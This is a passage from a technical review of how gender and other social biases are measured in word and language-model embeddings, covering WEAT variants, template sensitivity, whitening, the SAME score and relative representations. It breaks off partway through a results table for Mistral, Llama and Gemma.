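Averaging the vectors over more sentences before the test would reduce this noise. Bommasani and colleagues measured the benefit on a different task, which compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity. On one standard list of word pairs, BERT-base's agreement with the ratings rose from 0.52 with 10,000 sentences in total to 0.72 with a million, using the best layer each time. Vectors averaged over sentences also did better than vectors for words fed in alone, which probably never appeared as inputs in training.

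*Mind Your Bias* (2022) reran CEAT and three other tests based on WEAT. The CEAT scores were close to the originals and robust to different ways of combining word pieces. The older tests replicated less well. For GPT-2, the new scores differed greatly from those in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), which had adapted May and colleagues' sentence test to use the word's own vector. The differences might come from the templates or the model version.

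The replication also found an error in May and colleagues' code, which had retrieved ELMo's character embeddings instead of its token embeddings. The model computes character embeddings before it takes context into account. The 2019 adaptation reused the code, so it had the same error. ELMo's career/family score of −0.45, which made it look like the least stereotyped of the early models, is therefore not evidence about its contextual vectors. With the error fixed, ELMo had more significant biases than any other model in the sentence test.

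According to *Mind Your Bias*, results from different papers become more alike once such errors are corrected. Comparing models requires reproducible scores, but reproducibility isn't enough. Two teams that follow the CEAT procedure exactly will agree on GPT-2's score, but any distortion the procedure introduces will affect both teams' results.

### Templates that ought to be interchangeable

Most tests avoid the problem of context by using "semantically bleached" templates like those of May and colleagues, which are supposed to add no meaning. If the templates are neutral, the choice of template shouldn't affect the result.

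Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) tested this on uncased BERT-base in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*. They drew 20 random selections of professions, each with ten stereotypically male and ten stereotypically female jobs. They then computed a bias score for every selection with each of 11 templates, nine of them bleached and two of them ordinary sentences about an engineer and a nurse. Some selections should show more bias than others, and if two templates measure the same thing, their scores across the selections should have a correlation near 1.

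The correlations between templates ranged from −0.57 to 0.78 when the vectors came from the opening marker. A negative correlation means that the selections that looked most biased with one template tended to look least biased with the other. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, did not agree closely. The templates agreed much better when the vectors came from the target word, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.97, and several of the bleached templates gave nearly interchangeable results.

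This experiment varied the word lists and templates in a single model. It shows that the choice of template can decide which word list looks most biased, but it doesn't directly show that templates change the ranking of models. Delobelle and colleagues did compare models, applying eight bias measures to five of them: two sizes of BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Some measures used the models' vectors or predictions, and others used their performance on tasks such as guessing a person's profession from a biography. The correlations between the measures ranged from −0.80 to 0.94.

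Some negative correlations are expected, because a higher score means more bias on some measures and less on others. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 0.05 level, so nearly all of these could be due to chance. The comparison can't establish which measures agree, but it offers little support for substituting one for another.

Delobelle and colleagues conclude that bias measures depend heavily on the templates, word lists and vectors chosen, and that these choices remain subjective. They advise researchers to avoid vector-based measures where possible and to test the model on the task they intend to use it for. If researchers do use vectors, they favour the target word's own vector over that of the opening marker, because changes in the template affected it least.

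## Whitening the vectors before the test: seven models re-measured

Another way to make WEAT scores more comparable is to correct the vectors instead of the test. Ono and colleagues did this with whitening, a linear transformation that centres a model's vectors and gives them equal variance in every direction. They ran all ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Of the 70 results, 22 gained or lost statistical significance, and GPT-2's scores on the maths and science tests went from negative to positive.

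Whitening clearly improves the cosines of the most anisotropic models, but it doesn't put effect sizes on a common scale. It also changed the results of a model that had almost no anisotropy to remove.

### How ZCA whitening works

Ono and colleagues first collected a large reference sample. They fed the contextual models up to 100,000 sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For static vectors, they took up to 100,000 words from the model's vocabulary. They then calculated the sample's mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

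The second step transforms the vector x of every word in the test:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting μ centres the vector. Multiplying by the inverse square root of Σ then rotates the space so that the axes follow the sample's uncorrelated directions, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates the space back. A direction with a variance of 100 shrinks to a tenth, and one with a variance of 0.01 grows tenfold. After whitening, the procedure runs WEAT on the new vectors with the usual formulas for s, d and p.

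ZCA stands for zero-phase component analysis. Ono and colleagues chose it from the many transformations that equalise variance because it moves the vectors least on average. The choice does not affect WEAT scores, because any other whitening transformation is the same as ZCA followed by a rotation or reflection, which leaves the angles between vectors unchanged.

The earlier toy example shows how whitening can undo a distortion. The third coordinate was 3 for *he* and *nurse* but 1 for *she* and *engineer*, so *nurse* scored 0.11 and *engineer* only 0.05. Suppose the three coordinates are uncorrelated in the reference sample, with means of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5. Whitening then turns *engineer* from (0.8, 0.6, 1) into (0.6, 0.2, −0.2), and *he* from (1, 0, 3) into (1, −1, 0.2). The third coordinate now has little influence, and s is 0.76 for *engineer* and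 −0.76 for *nurse*.

### Mean cosines before and after

The seven models are GloVe, word2vec, cased BERT-base, RoBERTa-base, GPT-2, and two versions of BERT and RoBERTa retrained with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart. The GloVe vectors are a smaller set than the one in the original WEAT paper, with 100 numbers per word. Ono and colleagues measured anisotropy as the mean cosine among 2,000 random vectors:

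| Model | Mean cosine before | Mean cosine after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.211 | 0.113 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.042 |

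The values before whitening are higher than those Timkey and van Schijndel found for the same final layers (0.370 for BERT, 0.745 for RoBERTa and 0.885 for GPT-2). Timkey and van Schijndel compared single tokens, whereas Ono and colleagues used whole sentences. Ono and colleagues don't specify how they turned a sentence into one vector, but if they averaged its token vectors, we would expect higher cosines, because averaging keeps the component that all the tokens share and cancels much of what is particular to each.

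We can check this with the idealised model in which every vector is the sum of a shared part and an individual part. Averaging about eight unrelated tokens would raise BERT's mean cosine from 0.37 to 0.82, and averaging seven would raise RoBERTa's from 0.745 to 0.95. Both token counts are plausible for sentences, whose tokens are partly related. Explaining GPT-2's increase would require averaging more than 40 tokens, so something else probably contributes, perhaps the unusual values that its rogue dimensions take for the first token of an input.

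The fall to nearly zero is expected. Whitening gives the reference sample a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction, so the cosines between other vectors of the same kind must average close to zero. The figures confirm that the calculation worked, but they don't show that the words in the gender tests are now evenly spread, because those vectors come from a different procedure. Ono and colleagues computed the whitening matrix from sentences but applied it to word vectors, which they produced with the averaging procedure of Bommasani and colleagues, using final-layer vectors and up to 20 sentences per word.

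The standard deviations may matter more for comparing models. Before whitening, BERT's cosines varied about 23 times as much as GPT-2's. Afterwards, all five contextual models have a standard deviation between 0.041 and 0.048, not far from the 0.036 that random directions in 768 dimensions would give. This suggests that whitening could bring raw association scores much closer to a common scale, but Ono and colleagues report only effect sizes, which already cancel any uniform difference in scale. Whitened raw scores would also fail the magnitude-comparability condition, because the range of s would still depend on the length of the normalised attribute difference.

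### Agreement with human judgements

Evenly spread vectors are useful only if their cosines still reflect meaning. Ono and colleagues tested this on three sets of human ratings. WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 contain pairs of words, and STS-B contains pairs of sentences. The scores below are rank correlations between the model's cosines and the ratings:

| Model | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
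| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.412 → 0.465 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.266 → 0.457 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.097 → 0.411 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.441 → 0.469 | 0.707 → 0.684 |

GPT-2 improved the most. Before whitening, its cosines had almost no relation to the SimLex ratings, so there was little reason to trust a WEAT score built from them. All three highly anisotropic models improved on both word lists, which is relevant to WEAT because it compares words.

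BERT and both SimCSE models got worse on sentences. The mismatch between sentences and words can't explain this, because the whitening matrix came from sentences. Ono and colleagues suggest that for the SimCSE models, Wikipedia may differ too much from the text those models were optimised on. Whitening may also lose some meaning by shrinking high-variance directions that carry it.

None of these benchmarks measures gender associations. A model can rank *car* and *automobile* as more similar than *car* and *fruit* and still misplace *algebra* relative to *he* and *she*.

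### Changes over seventy results

At a threshold of p < 0.05, 12 of the 70 results lost significance after whitening, 10 gained it and 48 kept their status. In seven of those 48, the score was significant both times but moved by more than 0.5. Ono and colleagues count these seven and the 22 changes in significance as 29 results that whitening substantially altered.

This total leaves out scores that moved by more than 0.5 but weren't significant before or after whitening. The appendix contains six of them, including both of GPT-2's reversals on the gender tests. With these included, whitening substantially changed 35 of the 70 results.

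After whitening, 12 results lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were on the three race tests, which compare how closely European-American and African-American names are associated with pleasant words. Four of the 10 gains were on the two tests that check whether flowers are more closely associated with pleasant words than insects are, and musical instruments more than weapons. An anisotropic model's corrected score can therefore be higher or lower than its uncorrected one.

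The tests on flowers and instruments are also a good check on the method, because hardly anyone disputes the right answer. Before whitening, GPT-2 had a d of −0.87 on instruments and weapons, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant than instruments. After whitening, its d was 1.05. BERT and RoBERTa also gained significant scores in the expected direction. But SimCSE-RoBERTa fell from 1.47 to 0.15 on the same test and lost an association that it almost certainly should have, so whitening can hide real associations as well as uncover them.

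### Gender scores for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

These are the effect sizes for the three standard contextual models, with p-values in brackets:

| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, before | 0.99 (0.022) | 1.54 (0.0003) | 0.48 (0.174) |
| BERT, after | 1.21 (0.005) | 1.51 (0.0007) | 1.15 (0.008) |
| RoBERTa, before | 1.44 (0.0008) | 0.03 (0.480) | −0.28 (0.711) |
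| RoBERTa, after | 1.17 (0.008) | 0.68 (0.088) | 0.50 (0.166) |
| GPT-2, before | 0.30 (0.290) | −0.58 (0.864) | −0.54 (0.853) |
| GPT-2, after | 0.59 (0.126) | 0.69 (0.087) | 0.81 (0.053) |

Whitening changed the significance of only one of the nine results, BERT's on science, but it had more effect on the ranking of the models. BERT now ranks first on every test. On career/family, RoBERTa was well ahead of BERT before whitening and is now 0.04 behind. GPT-2 was last on all three tests, but now ranks above RoBERTa on science and level with it on maths.

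Whitening also brought the models' scores closer together. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 2.12 to 0.83 on maths/arts, and it shrank on the other two tests too. Much of the original difference between the models' scores therefore depended on the geometry that whitening removes.

Whitening barely changed BERT's maths score, although it reduced the mean cosine between random vectors from 0.821 to almost zero. The extraction procedure affected the score far more. Using a different procedure, Silva and colleagues reported a maths score of −0.04 for the same cased BERT-base, 1.58 below the unwhitened score here.

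### Why rescaling cannot reverse a score

If anisotropy only shrank every s by the same factor, the 1 − α of the idealised model, whitening could not have changed the signs of GPT-2's scores, because a positive factor cancels in d. A reversal requires a distortion that differs from word to word. As a simplified example, suppose the ordinary directions in GPT-2 place the maths words 0.02 further towards the male side than the arts words, while a few dominant directions place them 0.03 further towards the female side. The total gap is −0.01, so d is negative. Reducing the dominant directions' contribution to a tenth would leave a gap of 0.02 − 0.003 = 0.017, and d would be positive.

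Whitening subtracts the mean and equalises the variance. Ono and colleagues don't report scores after subtracting the mean alone, so we can't tell which step reversed GPT-2's results. Equalising the variance probably mattered, since Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean alone did not repair GPT-2's final layer.

The reversals are good evidence that geometry can determine the sign of a WEAT score, but weaker evidence about GPT-2's stereotypes, because the scores were not significant before or after whitening. The science result came close, at p = 0.053. The two tests also overlap, so the second reversal adds little evidence. A cautious reading is that the unwhitened scores gave no good reason to believe that GPT-2 reverses the stereotype, and that the whitened scores lean towards the usual stereotype without establishing it.

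### How far to trust the corrected scores

If whitening worked only by removing anisotropy, it should have the largest effect on the results of the most anisotropic models. The table below compares each model's mean cosine before whitening with the number of its results that gained or lost significance. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the mean absolute change in d over the ten tests.

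| Model | Mean cosine before | Results that changed significance | Average change in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 of 10 | 0.45 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 of 10 | 0.27 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 4 of 10 | 0.29 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 3 of 10 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 of 10 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 of 10 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 of 10 | 1.05 |

Unlike GPT-2, RoBERTa does not fit the expectation. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that RoBERTa's result changed significance on only one test, and suggest that the position of the test words relative to the dominant directions also matters. Counting only changes in significance understates RoBERTa's changes, since its effect size d moved by more than 0.5 on four tests. Even so, its average change is slightly smaller than that of word2vec, which had very little anisotropy before whitening.

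The word2vec results are harder to explain. The model's d fell from 0.97 to 0.09 on maths/arts and from 1.14 to 0.59 on science/arts, and both scores lost significance. GloVe's maths score hardly changed, going from 1.28 to 1.27. The two models gave fairly similar maths results before whitening, but afterwards only GloVe's showed a maths stereotype. Word2vec's original score may have been inflated, but its agreement with human ratings fell on two of the three benchmarks, so there is little sign that whitening improved its vectors.

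One possible cause is noise. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, including directions in which the original vectors hardly differ. If those small differences are mostly accidents of training, enlarging them adds random variation to every cosine. Ono and colleagues limit this by adding a constant of 0.001 to each variance before taking the inverse square root. For a direction with a variance of 0.0001, the constant reduces the scaling factor from 100 to about 30.

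Adding the constant 0.001 to the variances makes the results depend on vector length again. WEAT itself gives the same result if every vector in a model becomes ten times longer, but the variances become 100 times larger, so the constant has less effect on them. The same constant therefore reduces noise more in a model with short vectors than in one with long vectors. Ono and colleagues did not test other values and list this as a limitation.

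The re-measurement also used only Wikipedia as its reference text. In the toy example, whitening corrected the ranking because the third coordinate had a standard deviation of 5 in the reference sample. If it had been 1, *engineer* would have scored −0.59 and *nurse* 0.59, and the ranking would have stayed wrong. Reddit comments or news could give different variances than Wikipedia does, and therefore different bias scores for the same model.

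A more basic objection to comparing models this way is that whitening equalises the variance in every direction, including any direction that separates male words from female words. If someone debiased a model by shrinking every vector's component in that direction to a tenth of its size, and then estimated a new whitening matrix, whitening would undo the shrinking. Apart from the effect of the small constant, all the WEAT scores would be the same as before the debiasing. Whitening would also remove the difference between two models that differ only in how strongly gender spreads out their vectors.

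Ono and colleagues say whitening makes WEAT scores comparable across models with different degrees of anisotropy. It does remove one obstacle, but the whitened d is still a gap divided by a spread, with a ceiling of about 2, near which large differences in separation produce only small differences in d. The study also has no models whose relative bias is known in advance, which it would need to show that the scores are comparable. The researchers themselves recommend reporting corrected scores alongside the uncorrected ones.

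The seven models do not include XLNet, even though a single coordinate determines nearly all of the cosine similarity in its final layer. The gender results for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 give no basis for predicting whether whitening would raise or lower XLNet's scores.

### Earlier corrections, including two for XLNet

Azarpanah and Farhadloo included a related measure, Mahalanobis distance, among their alternative distance measures. It is straight-line distance after whitening, but they estimated the covariance from each small set of attribute words instead of a large sample. With this measure, the number of significant results out of ten fell from five to two for BERT and from nine to three for GloVe, while GPT-2 stayed at three. This pattern differs from what Ono and colleagues found, which further suggests that the source of the covariance matters.

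Another approach is to delete the dominant directions. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured how well a model's vectors reflect valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant people find a word. They calculated each word's association with pleasant and unpleasant words and correlated it with human ratings. In GPT-2's top layer, where eight of the 768 coordinates make up more than 80% of a vector's length, the correlation was 0.32 for words placed in the sentence "This is [word]." After they subtracted the mean and removed the eight directions with the most variance, it rose to 0.76. XLNet's correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.76 with five directions removed, and most of the gain came from removing the first one.

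Wolfe and Caliskan then ran the ten WEAT tests on GPT-2, and eight of the effect sizes shifted toward the stereotype. This is consistent with the idea that dominant directions can hide associations. But some effect sizes, especially those for names, varied with the number of directions removed. Whitening requires choosing a reference text and a constant instead of the number of directions to remove.

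The deleted directions are also useful to the model. Wolfe and Caliskan trained a classifier to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it did as well with the top 11 directions alone as with GPT-2's complete vectors. They conclude that these directions hold sentence-level information that helps predict the next word. Removing this information is reasonable for a test of word meaning, but the result describes an edited version of GPT-2.

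Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023), in *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, left the vectors as they were and replaced cosine similarity. They trained a linear classifier to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones, then measured how far other vectors extend along the valence direction it learned. A coordinate that doesn't help separate the two groups can have little weight in this direction, however large its values are. In XLNet's top layer, the correlation with human ratings was 0.39 with cosine similarity and 0.74 with the learned direction. In RoBERTa's top layer, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.48.

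To measure bias, they placed the word *person* at the end of thousands of descriptions, such as "a young thin … female person", and compared its valence in descriptions containing *male* with its valence in those containing *female*. A positive effect size means that *person* was more pleasant with *male* than with *female*. The effect size was 0.01 for XLNet (not significant), 0.10 for RoBERTa and −0.93 for T5, Google's text-to-text model.

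The scale of these scores can also differ between models. Each description varies in eleven ways besides gender, such as age, weight and social class, and all of that variation enters the standard deviation in the effect size's denominator. If *destitute* and *ignorant* strongly affect the valence of *person* in one model, its gender score will be lower than another model's, even if *male* and *female* have the same effect in both. XLNet's 0.01 also concerns only pleasantness, so it can't show whether XLNet associates men with careers or mathematics.

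ML-EAT, the multilevel association test of Wolfe and colleagues, leaves the vectors uncorrected and measures association at three levels. The first level is the ordinary effect size, d. The second gives a separate effect size for each target group, and the third reports the mean and standard deviation of the cosines between each target group and each attribute group. The third level can reveal anisotropy that is not visible in d.

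On the maths/arts test, all four mean cosines in the smallest GPT-2 are 0.99, with standard deviations of 0.01 or less. The test therefore measures tiny differences between almost identical numbers, and Wolfe and colleagues suggest avoiding effect sizes in such cases. In GPT-2 XL, which has about 12 times as many parameters, the cosines lie between 0.31 and 0.36 and vary much more. The career/family score is 0.08 in the small model and a significant 1.17 in the large one (where the attributes are labelled work and home). Without the cosines, these scores are not enough to show that the larger model learned a stereotype that the smaller one lacked.

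Cosine differences can be small without anisotropy. In GloVe, the maths words have a mean cosine of 0.10 with male terms and 0.09 with female terms, and the arts words have 0.23 and 0.24. These differences of 0.01 produce an effect size of 1.05. The third level also shows that most of GloVe's career/family score of 1.81 comes from the female names, which are much closer to family words (0.23) than to career words (0.09). Male names are about equally close to family words (0.16) and career words (0.18).

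## Scores designed for comparison: SAME and relative representations

Some researchers leave the vectors as they are and change the score. Schröder and colleagues designed SAME, which divides a word's raw association score s by the largest value it could take in that model, so that every model's scores run from −1 to 1. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes each sentence by its similarities to 1,000 other sentences, then measures how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its base model.

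SAME scores have a common range across models, but a given value can still mean different things in two models. Jeliński and colleagues' method works fairly well on versions of one model, but they did not test whether it can rank unrelated models by gender bias.

### The definition of SAME

SAME stands for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings. Schröder and colleagues divide the raw score by the length of the normalised attribute difference:

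b(t) = s(t, A, B) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(t, â − b̂)

This leaves the cosine between the word and the female-to-male direction. *Engineer* has a raw score of 0.30 in the imaginary model P and 0.10 in the imaginary model Q, but its b is 0.3 in both.

For a whole list of target words T, the score is the average size of b, ignoring its sign:

SAME(T) = mean of |b(t)| over all t in T

SAME lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only if every word is equally close to both groups. Opposite leanings can't cancel, so the four jobs whose leanings of 0.3 and −0.3 gave a d of zero have a SAME score of 0.3, if the attribute difference has length 1. If a debiasing method shrinks every job's s by the same factor without changing the gender words, SAME falls but d stays the same.

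Because SAME uses the absolute value of b, a model that associates engineers with men and nurses with women gets the same score as one that does the reverse. The 2021 draft adds two companion scores. Skew is the mean of b with its sign kept, and the stereotype score is the standard deviation of b. If every occupation has a b of 0.2, SAME and skew are both 0.2 and the stereotype score is 0. If half have 0.2 and half have −0.2, SAME is still 0.2, but skew is 0 and the stereotype score is 0.2.

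With more than two groups, such as five religions, one direction is not enough. Schröder and colleagues pick one group as the reference and subtract its mean vector from the mean vector of each other group, which gives four directions for five groups. They scale the first to length 1. From each later direction they remove whatever it shares with the earlier ones, then scale it too. The result is a set of directions g₁ to gₙ at right angles to one another, and the word's score is

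b(t) = √(cos²(t, g₁) + … + cos²(t, gₙ))

This is the fraction of the word's length that lies in the space spanned by the group differences. The choice of reference group changes how the total divides between the groups, but not the total itself. When two directions overlap, everything they share is counted under the earlier one, so Schröder and colleagues recommend checking how strongly the directions correlate before interpreting the parts.

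### BERT models with known biases

Schröder and colleagues needed models with known bias to test SAME, so they used the 330 copies of BERT-base that they had retrained with chosen gender proportions for each occupation. To retrain the models, they put each occupation into 30 sentence templates, such as "the ___ enjoyed his lunch", and hid the pronoun so that BERT had to predict it. The average male share ranged from 25% to 75% across the models. They then used 20 new templates to check that the models' pronoun predictions had followed the proportions.

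They compared SAME with WEAT and with Direct Bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016:

Direct Bias = mean of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all target words w

Here g is a gender direction and c sets how strictly the score treats small biases. With c = 1, the formula is the same as SAME's for two groups except for the direction. SAME uses the average difference between male and female words, while Direct Bias usually uses the first principal component of the pair differences.

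| Score for single words | Agreement with the trained proportions (mean R²) | Difference between copies trained on the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| SAME | about 0.4 | 12.1% |
| WEAT's s | about 0.4 | 15.0% |
| Direct Bias | about 0.1 | 30.6% |

SAME and s have the same agreement because, within one model, they differ only by a constant factor, so the first column doesn't show whether the division helps. It also doesn't show that both scores followed the proportions well in some copies and badly in others.

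Schröder and colleagues then scored the whole list of occupations, so that each copy became one data point, which is closer to a comparison between models. They used BERT's own pronoun probabilities as the correct answer. SAME followed the spread of those probabilities across occupations more closely than d did, and the stereotype score did better than either. But only skew correlated significantly with a model's overall lean towards *he* or *she*, with an R² of 0.21. Even among copies of the same BERT, cosine scores barely indicated which leaned more male overall.

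This comparison was also between SAME and d, which differ in several ways. Schröder and colleagues didn't include the average of |s| without dividing by the length, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that division and how much from taking absolute values.

They also recalculated each score on random halves of the occupation list. The WEAT score moved by 4.0% of its possible range on average, and SAME by 0.16%. Part of this gap probably arises because real words' d values use much of the range from −2 to 2, whereas their cosines with a gender direction tend to stay near zero, so SAME can move only slightly relative to its full range. The most stable score was MAC, which averages a word's cosine distance to all the attribute words without contrasting the two groups. It moved by 0.10% but had almost no correlation with the biases that the training had put into the models,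 so a stable score does not necessarily measure bias.

### Why Direct Bias can follow two word pairs

Direct Bias also has a fixed range, from 0 to 1, but it did worst in the experiment because of how it finds the gender direction.

The first principal component is the direction g that maximizes the sum of the squared projections of the pair differences. Squaring gives long differences extra weight and discards the sign, so the result doesn't depend on which end of a difference is male.

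Suppose 25 pair differences each have length 1. Two point the same way, and the other 23 are at right angles to those two and to one another. The squared projections add up to 2 along the direction the two matching pairs share, but only to 1 along any of the other 23 differences. The first principal component is therefore exactly that shared direction, and Direct Bias does not measure bias along the other 23. The average difference has a cosine of 0.38 with the two matching pairs and 0.19 with each of the others, so every pair has some influence on it.

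BERT-base is close to this situation, with its weakly correlated pair directions and two outlying pairs that dominate the principal component. The proof that Direct Bias is untrustworthy, in the 2024 paper by Schröder and colleagues, uses an even simpler case. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

- Male words: (−1, 2) and (−1, −2)
- Female words: (1, −2) and (1, 2)

Both male words are on the left and both female words are on the right, so the horizontal axis separates the genders. But the words in each pair differ by 4 vertically and only 2 horizontally, so the principal component is vertical. Direct Bias therefore gives the maximum score of 1 to a target word at (0, 1), which is equally close to both groups, and a score of 0 to a word at (1, 0), which is closer to the female words.

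Schröder and colleagues looked for this effect in the retrained BERT models. In copies where SAME had done well, they measured the angle between the principal component and the average difference. The mean angle was 10.9 degrees where Direct Bias had done about as well as SAME, and 17.6 degrees where it had done much worse. At 17.6 degrees, a word's score along the principal component includes about 30% of whatever lies along the stray direction. If an occupation has a cosine of only 0.05 with the gender direction, that 30% can easily outweigh the gender component.

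The absolute value may also explain some of the gap in the table. Direct Bias can't distinguish male from female leanings, so for single words it can only track how far a proportion is from one half, which is probably harder to predict from noisy cosines.

### What a common range leaves out

In *The SAME Score*, Schröder and colleagues say that SAME scores can be compared between different embedding models. Their proof covers only the highest and lowest possible scores, not what the values in between mean.

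Dividing by the length of the attribute difference also discards information about how strongly a model separates gender. If a debiasing method moved the male and female words closer together, so that the difference between them shrank to a tenth of its length but kept its direction, and left the job titles unchanged, the raw scores would fall to a tenth. A program that ranks documents by cosine would then treat male and female phrasings almost alike, but SAME would stay the same. A researcher studying such a program needs the length of the difference as well as the cosine.

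A short attribute difference also makes the direction unreliable. Suppose each of 25 pair differences has a gender part, which all the pairs share, and a part of length 0.5 that is specific to that pair. If the pair-specific parts are at right angles, averaging shrinks them to a combined length of 0.1. When the shared part has length 0.5, the average has a cosine of 0.98 with the true gender direction. When it has length 0.05, the cosine is only 0.45. A word with a true cosine of 0.3 then scores about 0.13 instead of 0.29, plus noise from what remains of the pair-specific parts. This noise stays small in the raw score s, which is the cosine multiplied by the short length of the average difference, but SAME divides by that length and so enlarges the noise.

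SAME also has a floor set by chance, which differs between models. Because it uses absolute values, random errors don't cancel out over many words as they can in s. In a space with 768 evenly used dimensions, a random vector has an average absolute cosine of about 0.029 with any fixed direction. With 300 dimensions, as in the original GloVe vectors, the average is about 0.046. A list of words with no gender associations would therefore make GloVe look 60% more biased than BERT-base. If a 768-dimensional model's vectors varied in only 50 directions, and the gender direction lay among them, the floor would be about 0.11. Adding groups also raises the floor. It is about 0.068 for five religions in 768 evenly used dimensions, so a religion score and a gender score from the same model can't be compared directly. Replacing the gender words with unrelated pairs gives a random baseline that can estimate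 the floor for each model.

Finally, dividing by the length removes only part of the distortion from anisotropy. In the earlier idealised calculation, identical gender content would still get a SAME score about five times higher in BERT's layer 11 than in XLNet's.

### Ranking pretrained models with SAME

Schröder and colleagues tested SAME on different pretrained models by checking whether it could pick the more biased of two models. To keep the comparison easy, they used only models whose bias on a separate task was more than one standard deviation above or below the average.

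For two of the tasks, they trained classifiers on vectors from 22 pretrained models. One set of classifiers predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and the other detected toxic online comments. They measured bias as the gap between genders in how often a classifier recognised a true case. They also trained classifiers on debiased versions of the vectors, which gave them 66 in all. The third task used 26 models and CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. A model counted as more biased if it assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in a larger share of the pairs.

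These are the shares of correct choices for gender, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | SAME | WEAT's d | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations from biographies | 66% | 51% | 51% |
| Toxic comments | 58% | 53% | 57% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 17% | 100% | 0% |

SAME was the best of the three on biographies, though it still chose wrongly a third of the time on pairs that should have been easy. On CrowS-Pairs it was right only 17% of the time, while WEAT was always right. Schröder and colleagues suggest that WEAT did well because it and CrowS-Pairs test for the same stereotypes, whereas SAME ignores the direction of a bias. But ignoring direction would put SAME's score near 50%, so it doesn't explain a score as low as 17%.

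More likely, very few pairs of models qualified. One correct choice out of six would give 17%. The results for age on CrowS-Pairs are just as extreme in the other direction, with 75% for SAME and 0% for WEAT. When Schröder and colleagues used all the models instead of the extreme ones, they mostly found no significant correlation between any cosine score and bias on the tasks. The main exception was religion on CrowS-Pairs, where SAME and Direct Bias correlated with the models' preferences.

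The scores were more useful within a single model. The team removed names and pronouns from the biographies and measured how strongly the remaining text for each occupation leaned towards female words. In most of the models, for both s and SAME, the classifier tended to recognise occupations more often for women when their biographies leaned female. Task bias also depends on the training data and the classifier, as Schröder and colleagues point out, so no score of the vectors alone could predict it perfectly. Still, these experiments give little reason to trust SAME's ranking of two pretrained models.

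### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Jeliński and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is how a model's associations change when someone trains it further. They use relative representations, a technique from earlier work by Moschella and colleagues. They choose 1,000 anchor sentences and describe any sentence x by its cosine with each of them:

r(x) = [cos(x, anchor₁), …, cos(x, anchor₁₀₀₀)]

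Each model computes its own vectors for the anchors, so the 17th number in r(x) is always the similarity between x and the 17th anchor sentence, even though the 17th coordinate of the original vectors may mean something different in each model.

The test itself resembles WEAT with one target group at a time. For each group there are 50 neutral target sentences, such as "Women attend community events". The attributes are 100 positive sentences ("The morning light filled the room with warmth") and 100 negative ones ("They lived under oppression for decades"). The score B is

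B = (mean distance from r(target) to the negative sentences) − (mean distance from r(target) to the positive sentences)

averaged over the target sentences. The distances are straight-line distances between relative representations. The final result is the shift from the base model:

ΔB = B in the fine-tuned model − B in the base model

A negative ΔB means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. Suppose there are only two anchors, with the positive sentence at (0.8, 0.2) and the negative one at (0.2, 0.8). A target sentence that starts at (0.5, 0.5) is equally far from both, so B is 0. If fine-tuning moves it to (0.4, 0.6), it is 0.28 from the negative sentence and 0.57 from the positive one, so ΔB is about −0.28.

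### Results for Mistral, Llama and Gemma

Jeliński and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned models Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on harmless examples and another on a mixture containing harmful ones. They then blended the two copies' weights in five proportions, which, with the two original copies, gave seven versions of each model ranging from safe to harmful. They ran this procedure twice, once updating all the weights and once using LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only small additions to the weights.

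For each version and each group, they compared ΔB with the change in the model's outputs on three benchmarks. WildGuardMix measures how often the model gives harmful responses to prompts about stereotypes, DecodingTrust how often it agrees with stereotypes, and ToxiGen how often it continues hateful text with more of the same. If ΔB works, the correlations should be negative. The first number in each cell is for full fine-tuning and the second for LoRA:

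| Benchmark | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | −0.67, −0.61 | −0.68, −0.65 | −0.37, −0.04 (n.s.) |
| DecodingTrust | −0.82, −0.77 | −0.84, −0.75 | −0.34, −0.14 (n.s.) |
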